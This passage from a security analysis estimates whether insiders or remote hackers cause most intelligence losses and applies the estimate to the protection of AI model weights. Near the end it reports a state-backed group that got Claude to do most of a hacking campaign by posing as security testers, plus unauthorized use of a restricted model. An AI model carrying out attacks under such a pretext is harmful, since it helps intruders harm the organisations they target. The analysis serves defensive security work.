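| Who first took the files out of the agency? | Insider | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| What has a court established? | Insider | 13 | 7 | 1 |
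| Which acts did the foreign theft require? | Mixed | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| How did the foreign service finally get the files? | Remote | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Insiders lead remote intruders by six under the first two rules, five under the third and four under the last. The third rule, which the count uses, best fits the reported events, because Russia could not have taken the files from Pho's home if he had left them at work. An agency choosing its defences might still prefer the first rule, because stopping Pho from leaving work with the files would have prevented the theft, however the hackers reached his computer.

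### The Shadow Brokers: three explanations still open

In the summer of 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for hackers linked to the NSA. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) dates the leaks from that summer until 2017.

An insider may have given away or lost control of the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published. The search for a source led the FBI to Harold Martin's hoard, but the Shadow Brokers went on publishing after his arrest. Someone may instead have broken into an NSA system or an outside server from which the agency launched attacks. The tools could also have come from a target. To use a hacking tool, an agency has to send at least part of it to someone else's computer, where a capable victim can record and study it.

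In 2019 the American security company Symantec found evidence that bears on the last of these. Its report *Buckeye* describes a Chinese group of that name that was using Equation Group tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Axios dates the first use to March 2016, when Buckeye deployed a version of a back door called DoublePulsar. The group's versions of the tools differed from the leaked ones, which suggests that it had obtained them separately.

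Symantec thought that Buckeye might have built its version of the tool from traces in captured network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. But Threatpost reported that Symantec also did not rule out a hacked server or a recruit close to the Equation Group as the source. In *UPSynergy*, a follow-up by the security company Check Point, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) noted that the group seemed to have developed capabilities of its own, which is consistent with it rebuilding the tool but does not prove that it did. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity team, said in its memo *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) that nobody knows how the group got the tool.

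Symantec's finding shows that a foreign group can hold a version of an agency's tool even if nobody took a copy from the agency. It explains less about the Shadow Brokers, who also released internal presentations and notes that the NSA would have had no reason to send to a target. Those documents make an insider or a hacked server more likely than captured traffic, but they do little to show which of those two it was. An NSA operator might also have mistakenly left the files on an outside server where a hacker found them, which would be a mixed case of insider error and remote intrusion.

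As of 2026, the public record does not show who the Shadow Brokers were, when someone copied the files, or whether one person or several were responsible. It also does not show whether their tools and Buckeye's shared a source.

### Whether the errors lean one way

German investigators suspected traitors when the Allies were breaking a cipher. The CIA spent years considering compromised communications, a breached embassy and bad luck as explanations for losses while a traitor was at work. If most agencies erred as the Germans did, some losses attributed to insiders were really technical, whereas if most erred as the CIA did, the count of insider losses is too low. Because the two cases point in opposite directions, they do not justify a fixed adjustment to the count, but they are a reason to allow for more error on both sides.

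Trust weakened both inquiries, since the German experts trusted a cipher they had approved and the CIA's officers trusted one another. If that is typical, an agency confident in its network will tend to suspect an insider, and one confident in its staff will tend to suspect remote intrusion. An outsider who knows only the agency's conclusion cannot tell how much to discount it for this bias.

Deception can also lead the victim to mistake an insider for remote intrusion, or the reverse, because whoever is stealing the secrets wants to protect the route that still works. The KGB steered the CIA away from Ames. In December 1941 Dönitz reported that a "special source" had confirmed that the crew of a captured U-boat had destroyed its cipher papers. Mulligan's research does not rule out that British intelligence planted the message or let it through.

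Once an agency has identified an insider as a culprit, it may also blame him for losses he did not cause, which can inflate the count of losses attributed to insiders. The CIA avoided this mistake with Howard because it could check which agents he had known about. Such a check is much harder when a spy and a hacker could have reached the same files. Misplaced blame changes the count only if the losses came by another route. The 1985 losses that Howard could not have caused came from a second insider, so blaming him for them would not have changed it.

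The table lists 12 losses to insiders and seven to remote intrusion. If three of the insider cases were actually remote intrusions, remote intrusion would lead ten to nine. That many errors are unlikely, since courts have confirmed the route in most of the insider cases. But an undetected insider could have helped with any of the seven remote intrusions. The newest entries have also had the least time to be corrected. A researcher compiling the same table in 1989 would have had to list the route as unknown for the agents whom Ames betrayed.

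## Estimating the losses that never became public

Anyone who knew how often each kind of loss stays secret could correct the public count. Let I be the true number of insider losses, R the true number of remote intrusions, and d_I and d_R their disclosure rates. The public record then contains about I × d_I insider losses and R × d_R intrusions. Dividing the first by the second gives the observed odds:

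observed odds = (I / R) × (d_I / d_R)

The disclosure ratio, d_I / d_R, is how many times more likely an insider loss is to become public than a loss from an intrusion. Dividing the observed odds by this ratio gives the true odds. If the ratio is larger than the observed odds, the true odds are below 1 and insiders no longer account for most losses.

Suppose the public record contains 12 insider losses and four intrusions, so insiders account for 75%. If 60% of insider losses become public but only 15% of intrusions do, the true totals are 20 insider losses and about 27 intrusions, and the insiders' share is 43%. The share falls below half because the disclosure ratio (60% to 15%, or 4) exceeds the observed odds (12 to 4, or 3). Disclosure rates of 20% and 5% would give larger totals, 60 and 80, but the same share, because the disclosure ratio is still 4.

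### The correction applied to the 23 losses

The table of major losses has 12 insider cases and seven remote intrusions, so the observed odds of insider to intrusion are only 1.7. Insiders would lose their majority if, for example, 60% of insider losses became public and fewer than 35% of intrusions did. The table below shows what the insiders' true share would be under five disclosure ratios. The percentages exclude losses still coded as mixed or unknown, so the uncorrected share in the first row is 63% rather than 52%.

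| Losses counted (insider to remote) | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 (no correction) | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear single route (12 to 7) | 77% | 63% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Intelligence organisations only (10 to 4) | 83% | 71% | 56% | 45% | 33% |
| Mixed and unknown counted as insider (16 to 7) | 82% | 70% | 53% | 43% | 31% |
| Mixed and unknown counted as remote (12 to 11) | 69% | 52% | 35% | 27% | 18% |
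| Only thieves who tried to stay hidden (8 to 6) | 73% | 57% | 40% | 31% | 21% |

Insiders keep a majority in two of the five rows at a ratio of 2, but are a minority in all five at a ratio of 3.

Assuming that all insider losses become public at the same rate is a simplification, because leakers publish what they take and recruited spies do not. Suppose that every leak becomes public, as does every theft by a gang that advertises it. The table's four leaks and the theft of the FBI's staff records then need no adjustment, but the other eight insider losses and six intrusions are only the public part of an unknown total. If half of such insider losses and a quarter of such intrusions become public, the true totals are 20 insider losses and 25 intrusions, and the insiders' share is 44%. If the rate is a quarter for both, the totals are 36 and 25, and the share is 59%. The insiders' share therefore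 falls below the observed 63% even if losses to spies are as likely to become public as unadvertised intrusions.

The formula does not work for technical compromises, because the table contains no confirmed case and dividing zero by any disclosure rate gives zero. If ten had occurred and each had a one-in-20 chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that none had become public. The estimated total therefore probably leaves out some technical compromises, and adjusting the figures for the other two routes cannot correct for this.

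### Testimony about state attacks

Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their remark is the best-known evidence on what share of such attacks is disclosed. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

If "vast majority" means at least four in five, at most 20% of intrusions become public. Given the observed odds of 1.7 insider losses to each intrusion, insiders would still account for most losses only if fewer than about 34% of insider losses became public. If it means nine in ten, that threshold falls to 17%. The remark therefore undermines the claim that insiders cause most losses, unless most insider losses are secret too.

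But RAND gives no comparable figure for insiders. Of the 32 people it interviewed, six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and two were experts on insider threats. People who defend computers see many intrusions but may hear little about spy cases. RAND also does not say how many of the experts made the remark, or how many attacks they were referring to.

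The experts were also describing attacks rather than major losses, and the victims may mostly have been companies or ordinary government departments. An agency has more reason to hide a serious loss than a small one, but a serious loss also involves more people who might talk. The remark covers only attacks the experts had heard about, so it leaves out any that nobody has discovered. If the experts' own government carried out some of the attacks, the victims may still not know about them.

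This testimony deserves some weight because the experts had access to secret cases and outside researchers do not. It is good evidence that few state intrusions are disclosed, but it cannot show that they are disclosed less often than cases of recruited spies.

### Soviet records of human sources

An attacker's own files can reveal thefts that the victim missed or concealed. For insiders, the fullest public example is Venona, an American project that decrypted some of the telegrams between Moscow and its intelligence officers abroad from 1943 to 1980. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) counts 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence, according to the messages. Herbig's study of public sources found only 209 American offenders in the nearly seven decades after 1947. The two figures cover different periods, and covert ties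 are a broader category than espionage offences, but the gap suggests that a public list can miss many insiders.

Nearly 200 of the 349 remained known only by cover names, including a Navy captain and two sources on the atomic bomb. Haynes and Klehr name only six people identified through Venona who were prosecuted, and say that the government eased the others out of their jobs or otherwise neutralised them. Even with a few additions, that is only about 2% or 3% of the 349.

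Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, was one of those who escaped prosecution. He was a far more valuable source than David Greenglass, a machinist there whom the government did prosecute. But Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and the only direct evidence against him was in messages that the government would not reveal in court. Officials knew about this insider loss and the public did not, as with the attacks that the experts described.

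Many officials did not know either. The CIA received no copies of the decrypted messages until 1953, and President Truman was apparently never told where the information came from. An official who says most losses by one route are secret may be right about the cases he has seen but know little about losses by other routes.

The Venona decrypts are incomplete. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, the codebreakers could read 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They could read 1.5% of the KGB's Washington messages from 1945. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, so there is little information to identify the people behind them.

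Almost every source in Venona is a person, but that would be true whatever the real mix of methods was, because the telegrams passed between officers who ran human sources and there were no computer networks to break into. For the Soviets, Venona was itself a technical compromise, and the project's own files could never have revealed that loss to them. The Americans could read the telegrams because the Soviet Union had reused pages of cipher material meant to be used only once. Moscow learned of the project decades before the public did, partly through Bill Weisband, a KGB agent who worked among the codebreakers.

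The second large Soviet record came from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain after the Soviet Union fell. Most of his material consists of notes he made in the archives of the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, according to the University of Maryland's digital archive. According to The Independent, the notes showed that by 1975 the KGB had 77 agents and 42 key contacts in American scientific and technical establishments. They also led to an 18-year sentence for Robert Lipka, who had spied on the NSA from inside. When the archive became public, about 300 Soviet spies in Britain and America were thought to remain publicly unidentified.

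One of the British spies in the archive was Melita Norwood, a secretary who had passed atomic research to Moscow. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis pointed out in a House of Commons speech, *Security and Intelligence Services*, that researchers had known one of her cover names from Venona for years. The book based on Mitrokhin's notes was going to identify her only by a different cover name. The public learned who she was because a BBC journalist, David Rose, worked it out.

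Mitrokhin's notes have the same bias as Venona. They came from the files of the First Chief Directorate, which recruited people, so nearly everything such an archive could contain concerned recruited spies. The notes also end too early to test the count of losses since 1985. The home secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that the material ran from 1917 to the mid-1980s (Hansard, 1999). The hacking that followed would appear in later files from other departments.

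### American and Chinese records of hacking

The files that Snowden took from the NSA suggest the opposite. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) drew on a secret intelligence budget that he had given to The Washington Post. Nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. The government acknowledged none of the operations. According to The Hindu, the best-known American operation of the period, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, became public only because of a technical error.

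RAND cites the 231 operations to show how much states invest in hacking. They are not a count of thefts, because American agencies define an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers, and call spying "exploitation". A separate $652 million programme, GENIE, broke into foreign networks to control them secretly, and most of its operations were spying.

GENIE had working implants, mostly hidden software, on 68,975 machines in 2011, up from 21,252 three years earlier. Its staff of 1,870 could make full use of only 8,448 of them, or about one in eight. Some implants only kept access open for later use, while others gave access to hundreds or thousands of further devices. The operators altered the machines' logs to hide what they had done, so a victim that checked its logs might have found nothing.

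These documents show that one country could run intrusions on a scale far beyond anything in the public record of the time. They give little basis for comparing hacking with recruiting, because they describe the part of the budget that paid for hacking. Even within that spending, the two methods overlapped, since CIA operatives or clandestine troops sometimes installed hardware by hand and the CIA's cyber unit had helped recruit several new human sources.

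China's equivalent record comes from I-Soon, a private company that hacked for Chinese police forces, intelligence services and the military. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of its files. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) found victims in at least 22 countries, with government among the most common sectors. An analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) counted 14 governments in a spreadsheet of data collected from victims. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that many of the files list the access gained and the kinds of data exposed in each intrusion, but the files contain none of the stolen data.

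Some of this was advertising and may be exaggerated. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* treated the documents' authenticity as undecided, but two employees later confirmed to the Associated Press that the leak was real. Recorded Future matched the company's computers and staff to three hacking groups that researchers were already tracking under other names. Security companies had therefore seen part of the activity without knowing that one firm was behind it.

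I-Soon told potential customers that it had hacked counterterrorism centres in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Neither hack is in the table of 23 losses, and both may be examples of the hidden intrusions that the correction is meant to account for, but nothing public shows that the damage was grave. SentinelOne describes I-Soon as competing for low-value contracts and earning $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for other ministries.

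I-Soon sold hacking services, so that is what its files document. Chinese intelligence officers who recruit foreign officials would have no reason to send their case notes to a contractor in Chengdu. It is not publicly known whether an employee or an outsider took I-Soon's files, so the cause of that loss would also count as unknown.

### From operations to losses

The attackers' records cannot go directly into the formula, because they contain counts of agents, implants, operations and victims, while I and R are counts of major losses. A recruited agent may deliver nothing of value, and a hacked machine may sit unused until someone replaces it.

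The rates used to convert people and machines into grave losses can determine whether insiders or intrusions account for more of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten of Venona's 349 people and one in a thousand of GENIE's 68,975 machines caused a grave loss. That would make about 35 insider losses and 69 intrusion losses. If the rate for machines were one in ten thousand, there would be only about seven intrusion losses, a fifth of the insider total. No public source gives either rate, and the two records are more than half a century apart and describe different countries' spying.

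It would be useful to have a list of one intelligence service's major successes over the same years, divided into recruitment and hacking, but none is public. Existing records still help in judging how secret each method is. Venona and the Norwood case show that a government can know about many insiders without disclosing them. GENIE and I-Soon show that states carry out many intrusions that their victims do not report.

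### The range of insider shares

There are good reasons to think the disclosure ratio is above 1. Leakers expose themselves, courts can reach insiders more easily than foreign hackers, and officials say that most state attacks remain secret. But the ratio could also be below 1, because a broad hacking campaign gives hundreds of victims a chance to notice it, while a careful spy may work undiscovered for a decade or more. The Soviet records also show that discovery does not always lead to disclosure.

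No source measures how likely insider losses are to become public relative to intrusions, so any range for this ratio is a judgement. A range of 0.5 to 5 allows for insider losses being anywhere from half as likely to five times as likely to become public. With 12 public insider losses and seven public intrusions, the insiders' true share would be between 26% and 77%. A narrower range of 1 to 3, which fits the evidence better, gives 36% to 63%.

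Chance widens these ranges further. With only 19 cases, the uncorrected range is about 40% to 80%, and a disclosure ratio of 2 lowers it to 25% to 67%. Recoding the mixed and unknown cases would change the limits again.

Either route would be unimportant only if its losses were far more likely to become public than the other's. Insiders would account for less than a tenth of the losses by these two routes only if their losses were more than 15 times as likely as intrusions to become public. For intrusions to account for less than a tenth, they would have to be more than five times as likely as insider losses to become public. The evidence allows an insider share of roughly a quarter to three-quarters. The true share is probably below the observed 63%, but it is impossible to tell from the public record whether it is below half.

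## Closed networks, connected AI developers and the route an attacker takes

Even an exact figure for the insiders' share would describe only the losses that got past the agencies' defences. Closed networks keep out hackers far better than they keep out staff, who need the files to do their jobs. The totals I and R in the disclosure formula therefore depend partly on where agencies chose to defend themselves.

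### How isolation changes the insiders' share

Suppose an agency keeps its secrets on systems connected to the internet. Each decade it expects one major loss to insiders and three to remote intrusion, so insiders cause 25% of its losses. The agency then moves its secrets to a closed network, which cuts the expected losses to intrusion to 0.3 per decade. Insiders now cause 77% of the losses, although the staff are no less trustworthy than before. If some of the blocked attackers start recruiting employees instead and insider losses rise to 1.5 per decade, the insider share reaches 83%.

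| Invented agency | Insider losses a year | Remote losses a year | Total | Insider share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected network | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Closed network | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 77% |
| Closed network, more recruitment | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 83% |

The insiders' share more than triples while total losses fall by more than half. A high insider share can therefore be a sign that isolation works, and is no reason to relax isolation. An official who saw only the final share might reconnect the network and spend the savings on vetting. Intrusions would then return to 0.30, and even if the vetting cut insider losses to 0.05, the total would nearly double, from 0.18 to 0.35.

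Isolation could still backfire if it pushed enough attackers towards recruiting insiders. In this example it prevents 0.27 intrusions a year, so insider losses would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.37 a year to cancel the benefit. If each insider loss did three times as much harm as an intrusion, a rise to 0.19 would be enough. The right budget depends on how much the next dollar would reduce each kind of loss, which can't be worked out from each kind's share of past losses.

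### The public cases by type of network

OPM, the US government's personnel office, kept its background-investigation files on connected systems. Hackers entered in May 2014 and eventually took files on about 21.5 million people. A House committee later found that OPM had been watching another intruder in the same network and expelled that intruder the same month the hackers entered, without noticing them.

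The CIA ran its own background checks and kept the results elsewhere, which protected the files, but its officers could still have been exposed. China could have compared the stolen records of State Department employees with the staff list of the US embassy in Beijing, and anyone missing from the records might have been a spy. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy as a precaution.

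The SolarWinds attack involved a longer chain of connections, which Nevo described in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The hackers first attacked companies that resell Microsoft's products and often keep access to their customers' systems. Inside a customer's network, they used a flaw in Microsoft's login software to collect everyone's user names and passwords. Nevo thought this was probably how they reached SolarWinds.

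The hackers who breached SolarWinds took over the system that assembles programmers' code into a finished product. Customers received a version with a back door that did not appear in the programmers' own code. After an update installed the malware, it stayed inactive for about two weeks and then contacted the hackers' servers for instructions. By one estimate, the hackers had undetected access for about 14 months.

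Each step relied on a connection that the victims kept open for ordinary business, such as a reseller's access or automatic updates. A closed network would probably have stopped the attack at its last step. Someone might still have carried the infected update in on a disc, but the malware could not have connected to the attackers over the internet.

The 2008 infection of US military networks shows how a determined attacker can cross that gap. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that it began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He said that a foreign intelligence service had placed the malware on the drive, and that it spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. The malware would have needed another drive to carry secrets from a classified network back to a connected machine, and no public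 account establishes whether that happened. The case counts as mixed because the attack needed someone with access to carry the drive.

Nevo said in the same interview that people had also plugged in stray USB sticks at several American nuclear sites. He added that anyone could pay $180 for a USB cable containing a hidden device that communicates wirelessly with an attacker. An employee who uses such a cable gives a closed network a connection its owners do not know about.

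Closing a network does not stop insiders, who can log in and carry material out of the building without such tricks. Chelsea Manning copied the war logs from a classified network onto a rewritable disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album. Jeffrey Delisle took reports home on a memory stick. Jack Teixeira at first typed out what he had read, and later took documents home and photographed them.

The table sorts the 23 major losses by where the thief found the material.

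| Where the material was | Insider | Remote | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified systems, paper files or memory | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Internet-connected systems | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Taken from a classified system to a connected one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not established | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed cases are the 2008 infection and that of Nghia Pho, who took NSA files home and put them on a connected computer. The unknown case on connected systems is the CIA's covert communications, which ran over the internet. The Shadow Brokers' source has still not been identified.

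The perfect split between insiders and intruders is weaker evidence than it looks. It follows partly from the definitions, because an attacker usually cannot enter a closed network unless someone carries something across the gap, and such a case counts as mixed. A successful attack on a classified network is also among the losses an agency would try hardest to hide.

Five of the 12 insider losses came to light between 1985 and 2001, when agencies kept more of their secrets on paper and states did far less hacking, so network isolation explains little of the lack of intrusions in those years. Since 2008, the table lists seven insider losses and seven remote intrusions, and the two groups still involve different types of network.

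There is little public evidence that closed networks have led attackers to recruit more insiders. In Herbig's study, the number of known American spies fell after 2010, although some later spies may not have been caught yet. The cases therefore support the first half of the invented example, in which isolation blocks intruders and leaves insiders, but the rise in recruitment from 0.10 to 0.15 is still a guess.

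### What differs at an AI developer

The clearest difference is that AI developers are connected to the internet. RAND assumes that a developer has to keep its models available online, usually through an interface that takes customers' requests and returns the model's answers. Customers receive only the answers, but the machines that produce them need the model's weights, and an intruder may be able to reach those machines by a route that a closed network would not have.

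Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He said that nobody usually audits the built-in software of the processors that run the models, and that some common tools come with a warning not to use them where security matters. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in the intelligence news outlet The Cipher Brief, went further. It cited some unnamed experts who believe that commercial products and practices cannot currently protect connected systems against states. The article's purpose was to argue for government help.

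The risk from insiders grows with the number of people who have access. Nevo doubted that the head of any leading laboratory could name 50 employees whom he was at least 98% sure would not steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, at 98% each, the chance of at least one leak is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With ten people it falls to 18%. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently and can copy the whole file. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require the ability to copy them, so a developer could keep the number of people who have it small.

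Private companies also vet their staff less thoroughly than intelligence agencies do. American agencies investigate an applicant's finances and foreign contacts, and often use a polygraph, a test that US law bars most private employers from using. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field most needed. Their agenda includes vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, which suggests that adequate vetting does not yet exist. Better vetting might help less than developers hope, since all 12 insiders in the table of major losses had passed their governments' checks.

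File size is the one difference that could favour the developers. RAND estimates that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice than copying the documents that Asif Rahman leaked, which would fit in an e-mail.

But a file's size offers only limited protection. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit a second, a common speed for an office connection. In Mandiant's cases, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days. A thief who spread the transfer over that time would need only about 1.5 megabits a second, less than a high-definition video stream uses. Harold Martin removed about 50 terabytes from his workplaces over two decades.

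An employee could fit terabytes on a pocket-sized drive, but he would usually first have to copy the weights from a distant data centre to his own machine. The size of the weights therefore hampers insiders as well as intruders, and may lead both to take something smaller. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the design that the weights fill in, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

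An AI developer's connected systems should raise the share of its losses due to intrusion, while weaker vetting should raise the share due to insiders. Nobody has measured either effect at an AI developer. In the invented example, a company with connected systems would need staff three times as risky as the agency's before insiders caused as many losses as intruders. Weak vetting could make staff that risky, but the fact that insiders dominate at agencies with closed networks doesn't show that it does.

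### Incidents at AI developers, by route

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although AI companies had suffered other breaches. But the weights of two well-known models had leaked before then.

In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model case by case. Within a week the weights were freely available online, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). As Nevo understood it, one person with a copy had published them. He did not consider this much of a security failure, because Meta gave the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

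A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. The company's chief executive said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. RAND cites LLaMA as a leading model that is known to have leaked, and says Mistral's is arguably another.

Both leakers were insiders in this report's sense, because they misused access that the developer had given to a partner. Neither had to take anything from the developer's own systems, so the two statements are compatible if "theft" means taking weights that the developer was still guarding. Bengio and colleagues' finding also covers only confirmed and public cases, so it does not rule out a theft that a company missed or concealed.

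The table lists these leaks and ten other incidents at AI developers and companies that work with them. It uses a looser rule for inclusion than the table of major losses, since few of the incidents did grave damage.

| Incident | Route | What the person or group obtained | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Insider (partner) | Weights | Published files |
| Mistral, 2024 | Insider (partner) | Weights of an older model | Company statement |
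| Ding, Google, charged 2024 | Insider | Documents on AI data centres | Conviction |
| Li, xAI, 2025 | Insider | Files on the Grok chatbot | Civil complaint |
| Engineers at Google, 2026 | Insider | Trade secrets | Indictment |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Insider | Possibly recordings of meetings | Criminal charge |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Remote | Discussions of AI designs | Press reports |
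| Mercor, 2026 | Remote | Candidates' data and possibly clients' data | Press reports |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Remote | Internal data and credentials | Company statements |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Remote | Entry to internal systems | Press reports |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Remote | Business records | Company statements |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Mixed | Use of a restricted model | Press reports |

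Linwei Ding's case is the only one of the insider cases to have reached a verdict. Fortune (2024) reported that Google hired him in 2019, and that prosecutors accused him of uploading hundreds of files to a personal cloud account starting in 2022. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them. This method could work for documents, but not for terabytes of model weights.

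In January 2026 a federal jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Axios, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, 2026). He faced up to 15 years in prison for each count of espionage and up to ten for each count of theft (US Department of Justice, 2026).

The evidence described here includes no convictions of the other employees. The US Department of Justice accused two engineers, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, of sending Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, with Samaneh allegedly sending hundreds. xAI sued Xuechen Li in August 2025, claiming he had downloaded confidential files after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock. According to The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Accuses Former Engineer of Stealing Grok Secrets for OpenAI*, the company says he admitted taking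 some of the material and covering his tracks.

In the latest case, Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder around 30 September, plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Security cameras had recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, and guards found a second recorder in a bag he had left behind. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he used his presence in the building to seek secrets he might not have been able to reach through his computer account.

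The intrusions mostly reached ordinary business systems. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of AI designs from a staff forum. The New York Times first reported the breach more than a year later, in July 2024. The newspaper said the hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. It also said executives had not told the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual.

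In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral had access to meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access only to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said that its model weights and source code were untouched. Cathedral had submitted its findings to Anthropic's reward programme for reporting flaws, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. In July researchers from Hacktron AI had entered OpenAI's internal systems through its developer community and received a reward, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

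The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos depended on both an insider and an earlier hack. Anthropic considered the model so useful for cyberattacks that it gave access only to selected partners. In April 2026, members of a private online group started using it on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they also guessed the model's location from details that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies people to help train AI models.

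The group had nothing to do with the Mercor breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a gang called Lapsus$ got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. If so, hackers have already taken roughly as much data from a company in the AI industry as a leading model's weights contain.

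The Mythos users could run the model but did not obtain a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off. Temporary use may still be enough for someone who wants a model's capabilities for a particular attack.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that senior US officials called Chinese companies' distillation of American models "stealing". Distillation needs neither an insider nor a break-in, so it resembles a technical compromise, although the competitor gets an imitation rather than the weights. Nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted the complaint, came from distillation.

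Of the 12 incidents that did not involve distillation, six were by insiders, five were remote intrusions and one was mixed. These are too few incidents, with too many kinds of harm, to produce a percentage useful for planning. Like the count of spies, this count also includes only cases that became public. Four of the insider cases are public because someone went to court. Two of the intrusions are public because researchers reported their own work, and another because OpenAI admitted that its models had caused it.

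No government has publicly attributed any of the five intrusions to a foreign state. States may not have succeeded, or their victims may not have noticed or disclosed it. Both known leaks of model weights happened through partners, so sharing copies is a proven risk. These two cases provide little evidence about how likely someone is to steal weights that a developer keeps to itself.

### Whether AI is making intrusion cheaper

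Nevo pointed out that in the SolarWinds operation a person manually controlled each of the attacks on more than 200 organisations. The need for skilled labour limits how many targets even a state can attack at once, but AI could loosen that limit.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People still approved the important steps, including the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. The group mostly used openly available hacking tools.

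If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This assumes that tactical labour was the bottleneck and that the AI's work was as good as a person's. The hackers broke into only a few of their targets. The 10% to 20% estimate comes from the company that sells the model, which studied the campaign through its own records, so nobody outside the company has been able to check it fully.

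The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, reported during 2026 that new models in its tests could complete longer attacks on simulated networks with less human help, and that this ability was growing quickly. A test network is easier to attack than the network of a company whose security staff are watching for intruders and can respond.

The Cathedral incident is closer to a real attack. Cathedral's human researchers tried to get into Anthropic for a few days without success, and its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours. But Cathedral was advertising its own abilities, and the humans' earlier work may have helped the agents. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the start-up reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

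Defenders benefit from the same tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. A company that repairs flaws quickly may stay ahead of attackers, but it also depends on suppliers that may be slower, and Cathedral got in through suppliers' software.

AI may also make insiders easier to recruit. Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in a talk summarised by the law firm Steptoe that technology, and AI in particular, had changed how foreign services recruit insiders. Recruiters now make much of their approach online. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say that someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely listen to a recorder. An insider with few technical skills could get similar help.

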